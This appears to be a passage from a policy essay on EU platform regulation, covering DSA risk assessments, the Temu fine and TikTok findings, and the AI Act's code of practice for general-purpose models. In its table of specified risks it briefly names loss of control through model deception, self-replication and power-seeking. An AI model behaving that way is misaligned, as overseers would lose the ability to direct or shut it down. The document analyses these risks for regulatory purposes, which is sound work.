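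A severity rating of 3 is the highest at Snapchat but the middle one at TikTok. Converting the ratings to a common scale wouldn't make them comparable, because the platforms also use different criteria for severity. X and Google consider whether the harm can be remedied, while Meta and TikTok consider what kind of harm it is and which groups of people it affects.

Many platforms give each risk one rating before their precautions and another afterwards. Meta rated child sexual abuse material at tier 5 before precautions and tier 2 after them on Facebook, and at tier 4 and tier 2 on Instagram. Pinterest rated illegal content as a whole, and moved it from medium to low. Readers cannot tell from these ratings which of the three services is safest. Facebook's three-tier fall reflects Meta's judgement that its precautions work well, but showing how often users still come across such material would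 require a rate or a count. The ratings that Watolla cites come from reports dated 2024, so ratings in later reports may be easier to compare.

The mismatched ratings are good evidence that firms left to choose their own methods will choose different ones. They are weaker evidence against open-ended duties, because they all concern risks that the Act names. The Act gave the reports four common groups of risks to cover but no common scale for rating them. A closed list would probably produce the same confusion if firms still chose their own scales, whereas a legislator could prescribe one scale for every risk, including those that firms identify themselves.

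### An official overview without a ranking

The Act also requires regulators to analyse the assessments. Under Article 35(2), the European Board for Digital Services, in which national regulators work with the European Commission, must publish a yearly report on the "most prominent and recurrent" systemic risks and on best practices for reducing them. It published the first on 18 November 2025. The announcement, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*, highlighted mental health, the protection of minors and the effects of new technologies such as generative AI.

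Watolla's main criticism is that the Board summarised what platforms and civil society groups had told it without examining it. The Board went through the four groups in the Act's order, without working out which risks were more common or how they varied between countries. It also listed precautions without judging whether they worked, though UKE's *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025), a notice from the Polish regulator, described them as "effective". One of Watolla's objections seems to rest on a misreading. She takes the Board's remark that it gives no overview of risks that "would have materialised" to mean that it left out foreseeable harms. The Board appears to have meant that it was describing risks, not counting harms that had already happened.

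The second report, by the European Board for Digital Services (2026), covers 23 platforms and 2 search engines. It again follows the order of the four groups and does not call any practice "best" or even "good". It is promising that the Board includes risks the platforms did not report, provided that several independent experts or civil society organisations support them, because this gives outsiders a way to point out risks that a firm has missed. But platforms will learn little from the report about how good an assessment must be, because the Board warns that nothing in it is guidance on complying with Article 34 or 35. This caution is understandable, since the Commission was investigating some of the same platforms at the time.

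### Temu's chargers and toys

On 28 May 2026 the Commission fined Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, €200 million for failing to assess its risks properly. The fine gave the first real indication of the standard required. The Board describes the decision as the first non-compliance decision under the Act's risk-assessment framework. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025, but that fine concerned transparency.

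Temu had submitted an assessment for 2024, but the Commission judged it poor in *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission found that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of gathering evidence about its own shop, and had seriously underestimated how often customers come across illegal products. Temu had also failed to examine properly whether its recommender system and the influencers who promote its products could spread illegal products further.

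To prove this, the Commission had an independent testing organisation buy products from Temu. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained chemicals above the legal limits or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child. Data from customs and market surveillance authorities supported these results. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, had already complained about Temu in May 2024 and later found toys with up to 240 times the permitted amount of phthalates, chemicals linked to reproductive harm.

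In the Sturgill case, the American government lost largely because it could not show how much heat was too much. The Commission had an easier task because product law already defines when a charger is illegal. It only had to show that illegal products were common and that Temu had failed to notice.

Temu called the fine disproportionate and pointed out that the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect its current systems. The Commission opened proceedings in October 2024 and took 19 months to reach a decision. This delay is a weakness, because an AI developer might release several new models in that time. Still, a penalty for an old assessment can improve the next one. On 26 October 2026 the Commission accepted a plan for Temu to act on the decision. Under the plan, Temu will analyse the risks of its own platform and use "reliable metrics" to check whether its precautions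 work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu has four months to act, so as of December 2026 nobody knows whether the new assessment will be better.

A second case against Temu concerns its precautions rather than its risk assessment. In a preliminary finding published on 17 November 2026 (*Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*), the Commission criticised the company's product checks, moderation and penalties for sellers.

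### TikTok and a harm without a definition

The cases against TikTok are further from a conclusion but more interesting for the design of lists. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed the risks of infinite scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations, which can encourage compulsive use. Help Net Security's *TikTok under EU pressure to change its addictive algorithm* (2026) lists the changes the Commission suggested, including phasing out infinite scroll and adding screen breaks at night. Preliminary findings on the protection of minors followed in July. On 6 November the Commission added a preliminary finding about "rabbit holes". A user who watches videos about sadness or body image receives more of them, and the repetition can harm vulnerable people.

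Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that under the November finding, assessing the effect badly would breach Article 34, and doing too little about it would separately breach Article 35. All the findings against TikTok remain preliminary in December 2026. If the Commission confirms them, it can impose a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. TikTok described the February findings to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, as "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

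Article 34 does not mention infinite scroll or addictive design. Isola notes in an earlier article, *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (2026), that "addictive design" still has no precise definition. The Commission could still act because the fourth group names the interest at stake, people's physical and mental well-being, and the Act's preamble mentions behavioural addiction. If legislators had listed design features instead, they would have had to anticipate each one. TikTok can object, as MacDougall did about "excessive heat", that the law doesn't specify which features are too compelling, or how compelling is too much, so a company may not know it is breaking the law until the Commission tells it.

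### Can regulators enforce an open-ended duty?

The Temu decision shows that a general duty to identify risks can be enforced, at least in some cases. The European Commission examined Temu's risk assessment, used its own evidence to show that the assessment was inadequate, and imposed a large fine.

Temu's illegal products belong to the first named category, and the harms in the TikTok cases belong mainly to the fourth. The Commission did not have to show in either case that a company had missed a risk outside the list. So far it has enforced a duty to assess named risks carefully, which is easier to enforce than a duty to discover unnamed ones. It has also been slow, issuing one final decision on an assessment in more than three years. The record is therefore encouraging for laws that require diligence about listed risks, but it provides almost no evidence about how the words "any systemic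 risks" would work without a list.

Defenders of the Act reply that guidance, audits and data access will make the whole duty enforceable. The case for guidance is the most convincing. Article 28, a separate duty to protect minors, is also general, and the Commission now enforces it using guidelines adopted in July 2025 as a benchmark. It could do something similar for risk assessments. The Temu decision has already made "diligently" more specific, since other shops now know that they need evidence about their own service. Some campaigners want to go further. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues that safer design requires clear, binding rules. Both proposals would make the law more predictable by making it more rule-like, but they would do little about risks that regulators have not thought of.

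Audits have produced fewer visible results. In describing its main evidence against Temu, the Commission cited the company's own reports, its replies to questions, information from third parties, the test purchases and the customs data. It did not mention the independent audit, though it did not claim that its list was complete.

Data access has more potential, because it could let outsiders discover risks that a company missed. *The Legal Significance of Independent Research Based on Article 40 DSA* explains that platforms could once withhold whatever data they wished, and that Article 40 now gives researchers rights to some of it. Progress has been slow here too. AlgorithmWatch's *Researching Systemic Risks under the DSA* (2024) warned that outside researchers knew much less than everyone else involved, and that this could decide whether Article 34 works well within a few years, after many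 years or never. In July 2026 the Board still described Article 40 research mainly as something for future reports to use. The Commission is also investigating whether Temu gives researchers the access it should, according to The Brussels Times' *EU hits Temu with largest-ever fine under Digital Services Act*.

Outsiders have still contributed a good deal, and enforcement has worked best where they could observe the harm directly. BEUC found the phthalates by having toys tested, and Dittmer points out that the November finding against TikTok closely echoes two studies by Amnesty International.

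### What platforms know that AI developers don't

Such observation is possible because the services are already running. By the time a platform falls under Article 34, it has tens of millions of users in the EU, their complaints, and records of what it has removed. Regulators can also consult a public database of moderation decisions. Most of the harms are frequent and individually small, so the Commission can learn how common they are from a modest sample, for example by buying a batch of chargers and counting how many fail.

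A developer about to release a new AI model has no record of how people have used it. AI laws are mostly concerned with harms that are rare and very large, and many of these have never happened, so a regulator can't estimate their frequency by sampling. The Commission faulted Temu for relying on general information about its industry, but before a release, an AI developer may have little other information to help it predict how customers will misuse the model or combine it with other software. It can still test the model and study what happened with earlier ones, and a regulator could fairly penalise it for doing neither.

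Article 34 comes closest to a developer's situation where it requires an assessment before a feature with a critical impact goes live. The Temu decision provides little evidence of how well that requirement works, because it concerned a shop already in operation. After release, a developer's position becomes more like a platform's. Once millions of people have used a model for a year, its developer has records much like a platform's, and a claim that it had no evidence about its own product is much harder to accept.

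## The EU AI Act and the drafts of its code of practice, 2021 to 2025

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed an AI law that would place its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, deciding who gets credit, marking exams and assisting judges. When legislators adopted the AI Act in June 2024, they kept a similar list and added an open-ended duty for developers of the most advanced models to assess risks. Independent experts then spent most of a year working out which risks those developers should have to assess.

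### Why a list of uses did not fit general-purpose models

The 2021 list classified systems by their intended purpose, meaning the use their provider supplies them for. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can see that recruitment is on the list and test the software on job applications. Carey points out that the Act never defines high risk in general terms. A system is high-risk because of its function, for example as a safety component in a machine, or because someone uses it in a listed sector.

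A general-purpose model has no single purpose to check against the list of high-risk uses. One customer may use it to rank applicants and another to write poems, and the developer may never find out. If the law classified the model by what its developer intended, nothing on the list would apply. Classifying it by what customers could do with it would bring in almost every item, so a chatbot developer would have to meet the requirements for uses such as exam marking and border control before selling its product.

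OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, in the middle of the negotiations. Carey describes how legislators then turned to what they called "foundation models" or "frontier models", and settled on "general-purpose AI model" as the legal term. They kept the list of uses for AI systems, which are roughly the finished products, and wrote separate duties for the models inside them. The older part of the Act grades systems by risk, but legislators divided models into only two groups, those that carry systemic risk and those that don't. A developer whose model exceeds the computing threshold can argue that it carries no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as carrying it.

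Carey thinks that separating models from systems leaves a gap. Few duties apply to a general-purpose product built on a model with systemic risk unless someone uses it in a listed area, even though people encounter the harm through the product. In the invented market crash, for example, the Act would not have required the brokers and hobbyists who built the trading agents to assess the danger of a crash, because share trading is not on the list of high-risk uses. If anyone had that duty, it was the model's developer, under Article 55.

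### What the Act requires developers to assess

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) quotes Article 55(1) in full. The article gives the developer of a model with systemic risk four duties. Three are to report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and intrusion, and evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses. The fourth, in point (b), is an open-ended duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources, whether they come from developing, selling or using the model. Because this duty covers use, a developer can't limit its assessment to what the model does in a laboratory.

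Article 3(65), which Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) adopt as their own definition in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

1. It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
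3. It can spread at scale across the value chain, from the model to the companies that build on it and then to their customers.

The words "reasonably foreseeable" make this duty wider in one respect than the American general duty clause, which covers only recognised hazards. Under the AI Act, a developer must also consider harms that its industry has ignored if a reasonable developer would foresee them. The developer in the market crash therefore could not defend itself just by showing that its industry was unaware of the risk.

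Recital 110 adds an open list of examples of systemic risk, although recitals only guide the interpretation of an EU law and impose no duties themselves. The examples include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes or economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The recital also lists dangers identified in international discussions, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, models that copy themselves or train other models, and harmful bias. Another is a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city, field of activity or community, which describes the market crash quite well.

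Under Article 56, those who draw up the code of practice must take international approaches into account, so discussions among governments and scientists outside the EU can change what developers assess without anyone amending the Act. The drawback is that international texts tend to cover concerns that governments already agree on.

### How much does "specific" exclude?

The Act does not specify whether to read the first condition narrowly or broadly. On a narrow reading, a risk counts only if it results from abilities unique to the most advanced models. Guiding a novice through the hardest stages of making a pathogen could qualify, because weaker models fail at it. Discrimination would probably not, because a small, outdated model can also reject job applicants unfairly. On a broad reading, a risk counts if advanced models add substantially to it. They might add to discrimination, for example,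 by being good enough that thousands of employers trust them with decisions they would never have given to an older model.

The text supports both the broad and the narrow reading. If the broad reading were right, the word "specific" would exclude very little, and lawyers generally assume that legislators intended each word to have an effect. Defenders of the narrow reading can also argue that the definition mentions fundamental rights as a type of damage, while "specific" concerns the cause. For example, a model that could read and understand every message in a country would threaten the right to privacy, and the threat would depend on the model's advanced abilities.

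Supporters of the broad reading can cite recital 110, which gives discriminatory content and harmful bias as examples. It would be odd to include them if legislators had meant to exclude such risks. Supporters can also cite the word "reach". One of the Commission's criteria for deciding whether a model has high-impact capabilities is whether it has 10,000 registered business users. The number of customers is not a capability in the ordinary sense, which suggests that legislators were also worried about how widely a model spreads.

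Hacker and colleagues think the law is wrong to limit systemic risk to the most advanced models. They see no good reason why large-scale manipulation, discrimination or false output should be systemic only when it comes from those models. They also think the limit conflicts with decades of research on finance, which looks for systemic risk much more in how components interact than in the properties of any one component.

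The benchmark for high-impact capabilities also changes over time, because it depends on what the best models can do. Carey calls the definition recursive for this reason. Suppose that only three models can find serious flaws in banking software, and that two years later dozens of cheap ones can too. On the strictest reading, the risk would stop being specific to the most advanced models just when far more people could cause it. A regulator could reply that the most advanced models still have the ability, but if that is enough, the word "specific" would exclude very little.

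In the market crash, the developer would probably argue that the danger is not specific to advanced models, because simple trading programs have amplified falls in share prices since at least 1987. The regulator could reply that those programs couldn't interpret an ambiguous report about a bank and act on it unaided, and that investigators traced the common reaction to this particular model. Hacker and colleagues have a category for cases in which many organisations fail together because they depend on one model. The losses are the same on either reading, but the regulator has the better argument on the broad one, while the outcome on the narrow one is very uncertain.

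### Three drafts of a list

The Act left much of this to the code of practice. Recital 116 says the code should help to establish a taxonomy of the types and sources of systemic risks. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed chairs and vice-chairs to write the code, choosing them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent machine learning researcher, chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment.

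They published the first draft in November 2024. According to the European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the second followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. Participants sent 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. Each draft listed some risks that every signatory had to assess and others for signatories to consider. The table shortens the wording of the first draft, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) and the same experts' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

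| Draft | Mandatory risks | Risks for consideration |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Major accidents; privacy infringements and surveillance; large-scale harm to health, safety, democracy, public and economic security, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, the environment, economic stability, human agency or society |
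| December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight (including automated AI research) | Accidents, malfunctions, and reliance on a few models; privacy, surveillance and illegal or harmful content; other large-scale harm to fundamental rights, health, safety, democracy, public security, economic stability, the environment, non-human welfare or human agency |
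| March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control (including automated AI research) | Critical sectors, accidents and infrastructure; free expression, non-discrimination, privacy and abusive sexual images; the environment, non-human welfare, financial stability, democracy, and illegal or false content |

Automated AI research means using models to do the work of AI researchers. The experts gave it its own heading in the November draft because it could make AI development faster and less predictable. They moved it under loss of human oversight in the December draft and under loss of control in the March draft, but developers still had to assess it.

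The treatment of discrimination changed much more. The first two drafts included it in the mandatory list of risks. The December draft covered, for example, models that many organisations use for important automated decisions, but excluded deliberate misuse. In March the experts removed discrimination from the mandatory list and mentioned it only among the rights to be considered.

In the March version, the experts demoted one right, the right not to suffer discrimination. Carey and others describe this as a demotion of fundamental rights, which is slightly misleading because privacy and most other rights had never been mandatory. The experts also reworded the item on manipulation, which had mentioned human rights in November and fundamental rights in December, to refer to significant harm on a large scale. As a result, none of the four remaining descriptions mentioned fundamental rights,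 although the one on manipulation still included exploiting people because of protected characteristics such as race or disability.

The December draft required developers to define tiers for every risk they identified, including a level they would consider unacceptable. Where possible, the tiers had to follow a fixed scale that allowed comparison between companies. In March the experts required tiers only for the four mandatory risks. They also dropped the common scale, because it contradicted the freedom they had given developers to define tiers in different ways. Large platforms had just published risk assessments that rated severity on incompatible scales, a problem the common scale might have prevented for AI.

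The drafts became stricter in one respect. The November draft allowed signatories to identify further risks, and the December draft required them to consider the additional risks. The March draft required them to select any other systemic risk that they could reasonably foresee and that was specific to high-impact capabilities. It is unclear whether this made the extra risks compulsory, because the experts' notes on the March draft describe them as risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate". Developers still had to document their selection in a report on the model, so the AI Office could at least see which risks they had left out.

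The code of practice never required developers to consider the risk of a market crash. The December draft came closest to describing that risk, in a passage on "single points of failures" when everyone relies on a small number of models. In March the experts dropped that passage but added an explicit mention of financial stability. A diligent developer reading the March draft would have seen the mention, but could have decided that the danger was not specific to advanced capabilities and considered it no further.

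### The dispute over the shorter list

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected to the March list within weeks. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) blamed a narrow interpretation of the Act that required a causal link between a model's most advanced capabilities and the risk. On this interpretation, CDT argued, developers would consider threats to fundamental rights only if those threats came from whatever made the model technically superior. The proviso in the search clause supports CDT's argument, even though the experts had listed rights for consideration. A developer that judged discrimination not to be specific to advanced capabilities had no obligation to assess it, however widespread it was.

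In the same month, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that a voluntary code was narrowing a law that Parliament and the member states had agreed on. The objection is strong if the broad reading of "specific" is right, but if the narrow reading is right, the legislators had narrowed the law themselves, though some of them may not have realized it.

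In their notes on the third draft, the experts explained that they had focused the list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the removed risks serious, but thought other rules dealt with them better, including the AI Act's rules on systems, the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act. They also wrote that the code should leave room for additional risks, so that it would not lock in "an inappropriately small set" at a time of great uncertainty.

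The argument that other laws already cover discrimination is convincing for a company that sells recruitment software, because recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses and the company has to check for bias, but it is less convincing for bias in the underlying model. Hacker and colleagues describe how a leading model's biased output could spread through hiring, lending and content moderation at once. Each employer and bank would see only its own decisions, while the model's developer could test for the common cause. Hacking is also a crime everywhere in the EU, so the same argument might seem to justify removing cyber offence. The difference is probably that an employer can be sued and wants to obey the law, whereas criminals and hostile states do not, so there is more reason to stop them at the level of the model.

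Industry complained mostly about the burden of compliance. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, welcomes several improvements but criticises provisions as too complex, too inflexible or "beyond AI Act requirements". It warns that such provisions would use up limited resources for risk management without clear benefit. This reasoning favours a short list of mandatory risks tied to advanced capabilities, even where a company does not ask for one, because each mandatory risk adds work. Under the March draft, a developer had to write at least one scenario for each risk it selected, tracing how its model could lead to the harm, and estimate how severe and probable the harm was. For the mandatory risks it also had to define tiers and try to find numerical indicators, so a list of six would have meant roughly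 50% more work than a list of four.

Companies disagreed about which risks belonged on a short list. Hugging Face, which runs the main platform for sharing AI models, criticised the November list in *EU AI Act* (2024), arguing that the experts had favoured remote and speculative dangers over likely ones. It complained that three of the six items relied mainly on malicious users exploiting a model's capabilities. It called loss of control speculative and said automated AI research was not a risk in itself, though it might contribute to other risks. It considered cyber offence and discrimination better grounded, but doubted that anyone could measure them in a model without knowing how people would use it.

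Hugging Face thought the list left out the most probable source of large-scale harm, which was companies putting immature AI into important services without any bad intention. Its example was a failure of AI-written code that causes an outage like the one in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Hugging Face wanted the code of practice to group risks by how they arise, and it wanted independent researchers, perhaps under the AI Office's scientific panel, to lead in identifying them.

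Hugging Face also had an interest in the outcome, because many small developers share models on its platform and are much less able than the largest companies to afford elaborate tests for biological weapons. Hugging Face made nearly the same argument about limited resources as the lobby paper, but for different priorities. It warned that effort spent on remote dangers would leave better-documented ones neglected.

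The December draft, published a week after these comments, partly addressed them. Automated AI research no longer had its own heading, and malfunctions and dependence on a few models appeared among the additional risks. But the experts did not accept that a risk needs strong evidence before developers must assess it. They cited the precautionary principle, which in EU law allows action before scientific data permit a complete assessment. This seems right for a catastrophe that has never happened, because the usual evidence would come only after it happened. Hugging Face's scepticism about loss of control was also a judgement about the models of 2024, and models have changed a great deal since. Its point about careless deployment has held up better, but the mandatory list never included that risk.

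### Did developers get to define their own risks?

Carey's main criticism is that the Act leaves developers to define systemic risk. He argues that the Act's benchmarks help determine which models carry such risk but provide no substantive criteria for identifying the risks themselves, a task left largely to the code. Because developers have most of the expertise, they can limit what counts as a systemic risk to what they can quantify and model. As evidence, Carey cites the code's third draft, which listed threats to fundamental rights only among the risks for potential consideration.

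He also worries about codes in general. Drawing on research into online gambling, he suggests that a code can help an industry develop its own morality, in which complying with the code comes to be treated as behaving responsibly.

Independent chairs led the drafting of the code's list of risks, and developers were a small minority of the participants. According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, about 1,000 stakeholders attended the first plenary meeting in September 2024. Model providers made up 4 percent of them, other industry 21 percent, and individual experts and academics more than two-thirds. The AI Office and a board of member states' representatives also had to judge whether the finished code was adequate.

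Signing the code does not end a developer's duties. The experts wrote in the preamble to the third draft that a gap in the code "does not absolve" developers of their responsibility to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Article 55 still applies to risks that are not on the list. In a note in the second draft, the AI Office wrote that systemic risk is a fundamental concept of the Act and must mean the same for every provider, including those that don't sign. Some of the list might therefore belong in the AI Office's own guidelines. The note suggests that the AI Office did not intend to let developers define systemic risk.

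Carey's evidence also fits his explanation poorly. If developers had steered the list towards risks they can measure, we would expect it to keep discrimination and drop loss of control. Researchers have measured bias in models for years, while Hugging Face complained that loss of control lacked even a clear definition. The timing also counts against his explanation. The December draft kept discrimination mandatory, and its practical criteria for selecting risks included whether developers could assess them. The experts deleted those criteria in the March draft, the same one in which they demoted discrimination. The legal argument about the word "specific" explains the change better.

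Even so, the reply only partly answers Carey's criticism. Attendance at a plenary is weak evidence of influence, and the chairs held separate workshops for providers. More importantly, developers could refuse to sign a voluntary code. Hugging Face pointed out that the items in the November list were the topics on which several large developers had already published safety strategies, and thought it easy to see why drafters seeking consensus would choose them. It offered no evidence that developers had demanded this, and they may not have needed to, because anyone writing a voluntary code has to consider what the most important signatories will accept.

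The preamble preserves a developer's duty to deal with unlisted risks, but it gives no method for finding them and no standard for judging the search. A regulator will also find it awkward to penalise a firm that followed an approved code in good faith. Carey is therefore most persuasive about risks outside the mandatory list, where the developer initially decides which risks it can reasonably foresee and which are specific to its model's capabilities. Both decisions affect how much work it has to do.

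### Thirteen categories from the academic literature

The experts could have started from published research and given less weight to what developers were already doing. A week or so after the first draft, Uuk and colleagues showed what such a list might contain. They searched three academic databases for work on AI and large-scale harm, using terms such as "catastrophic risk", "systemic harm" and "societal impact". This produced 1,781 documents. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, settled their disagreements by discussion, and kept 86. From a rapid review of these they derived 13 categories of systemic risk, listed here in alphabetical order:

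- control
- democracy
- discrimination
- economy
- environment
- fundamental rights
- governance
- harms to non-humans
- information
- irreversible change
- power
- security
- warfare

They also identified 50 sources, meaning conditions that contribute to these risks. The main ones include gaps in knowledge caused by AI's complexity, difficulty in recognising harm, unclear responsibility, and systems that operate too fast for people to follow.

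The four mandatory risks of March 2025 correspond, at least partly, to five of these categories. Loss of control matches control, CBRN matches warfare, cyber offence matches part of security, and harmful manipulation overlaps with democracy and information. Discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights and harms to non-humans appear only among the risks for consideration. Governance, irreversible change and power are not listed separately in any of the three drafts, although irreversibility was one of the features that developers could use to recognise a systemic risk. The absence of power is the most surprising. Uuk and colleagues define it as the concentration of military, economic or political power in the hands of those who control AI, and developers might well be reluctant to list a risk that they themselves could pose.

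The short list did not necessarily miss two-thirds of the danger, because Uuk and colleagues describe what the literature contains and deliberately do not judge whether any of the risks is plausible. A category can enter their list because academics like to write about it. The categories also overlap, since discrimination violates a fundamental right and a war can be irreversible. Although Uuk and colleagues adopted the Act's definition, they searched for work on AI in general, so they did not test each risk against the Act's condition that it be specific to advanced capabilities. Some categories also give a developer little to assess. "Governance", for example, refers to the failure of regulators to keep up with AI, which no company can discover by testing its model.

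The review is more useful as a warning about the kinds of risk a short list tends to omit. Uuk and colleagues found that systemic risks from AI typically build up gradually and rarely have a single source. Cyberattacks and biological weapons, by contrast, are fairly sudden, and a developer can trace them to a particular capability. The March draft also encouraged developers to look for high velocity when selecting other risks. A slow harm, such as growing dependence on a few companies, would have scored badly on that criterion however large it eventually became. The experts did not require a risk to have every such feature, but a busy developer would probably find the sudden dangers first.

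Thirteen mandatory categories would require at least thirteen scenarios for every model instead of four, and much of the extra work would concern harms that developers don't yet know how to test for. That is a good reason to keep the mandatory list short, but only if developers take the search for other risks seriously. The experts kept the four mandatory risks in the final code of July 2025. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the code also has signatories compile a list of potential risks, including risks to public health, public security and fundamental rights.

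## How the final EU code combines a list with a search for other risks

The final Safety and Security Chapter, which the European Commission published in July 2025, consists of ten commitments divided into measures. Under Measure 2.1, a developer that signs the code identifies systemic risks in two ways. It searches for any systemic risks that its own model could cause, and it also includes the four specified systemic risks, whatever the search finds.

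### The search for other risks

The search has three steps. The developer first compiles a list of risks that its model could cause and that might be systemic. Appendix 1.1 provides five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Like the groups in the Digital Services Act, these types are defined by the interests that could be harmed, so almost any large danger fits at least one. The appendix also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including major accidents, discrimination, privacy, the environment and economic security. The examples also include the concentration of power, which none of the code's three drafts listed separately.

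When compiling this list, the developer has to consider research, forecasts and other information that isn't tied to a particular model. It also has to consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses. Finally, it has to consider relevant information from the AI Office, the Act's scientific panel and bodies that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The AI Office can therefore require every signatory to consider a new danger by publishing a warning, without anyone amending the code, although a signatory could still conclude that the risk was not systemic.

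In the second step, the developer examines the nature and sources of each risk on its list. Appendix 1.2 gives three essential characteristics, which are the three conditions in the Act's definition of systemic risk. It also gives six contributing characteristics, such as high speed and chain reactions. Appendix 1.3 contains an expressly non-exhaustive list of 37 possible sources of risk. Fourteen are capabilities, such as using software tools, and ten are propensities, such as discriminatory bias. The other 13 concern how people supply and use the model, such as the number of users.

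The third step is to decide which of these risks are systemic. The chapter has no formula for this, but the word "essential" implies that a risk must have all three essential characteristics, however many contributing ones it has.

### The four specified systemic risks

A developer can't remove the four specified risks in this way. Even if its model is plainly useless to a biologist, the developer has to identify and analyse the CBRN risk, although the analysis can be less detailed where the danger is small. Appendix 1.4 defines the four risks as follows.

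| Specified risk | Core of the definition | What the definition adds |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents | Making it significantly easier for malicious people to develop, obtain or use such weapons or materials, or significantly increasing the potential impact |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably | Possible causes, such as misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking, or a model building or improving AI on its own |
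| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical systems | Significantly lower barriers or greater impact, for example because a model finds weaknesses in software and writes the code to exploit them |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Significantly stronger persuasion, deception or personal targeting, particularly over several turns of conversation or where people can't reasonably detect it |

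None of these definitions contains a numerical severity threshold like SB 53's. They use the word "significantly" instead, and each developer initially decides what it means. Under the chapter's glossary, the items that follow "including" are a minimum, so a new way of making cyberattacks easier would count even though Appendix 1.4 doesn't mention it. Where the appendix is unclear, signatories have agreed to interpret it in good faith, considering how probable and how severe the harm is.

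### What happens after identification

Most of the later duties apply equally to all the identified risks. Under Measure 2.2, the developer writes one or more scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm. It then gathers information about the risk, tests the model, works out the paths to harm, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It must also use independent evaluators, unless it can't find qualified ones or the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. After release, it monitors how the model behaves and how people use it.

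Measure 3.2 requires the tests to include open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour instead of working only through fixed questions. The stated purpose of this testing is to improve understanding of a risk that the developer has already identified, not to search generally for unknown dangers. Someone testing a model for cyber risks may well find something else, which the developer would then have to consider. But the chapter does not require anyone to run such tests for a risk that the developer dropped at the third step of the search.

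The two tracks have different rules for deciding how much risk is acceptable. For each specified risk, Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A developer might set a tier at the point where a model helps biology graduates complete a difficult laboratory procedure twice as often as they could with a search engine. Tiers are also the normal method for other risks, but the developer may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

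This exception is sensible because some risks, such as discrimination, don't necessarily rise in steps as a model becomes more capable. But it limits Measure 1.1, which requires a developer to describe the precautions it would need at each tier and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. Neither requirement applies to a risk without tiers, so outsiders get less warning of how the developer expects that risk to change.

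The developer must still describe and justify its criteria in its safety framework, leave a safety margin and proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that firms choose the acceptable level themselves but argues that setting it in advance stops them from adjusting it just before a release. That is a little optimistic, because a signatory can update its framework, though it must record how and why it did so and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it.

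### The market crash under Measure 2.1

The invented market crash involved no weapons, hacking, manipulation or loss of control, so it matches none of the four specified risks. A signatory would therefore have assessed the danger only if its search for other risks had found it.

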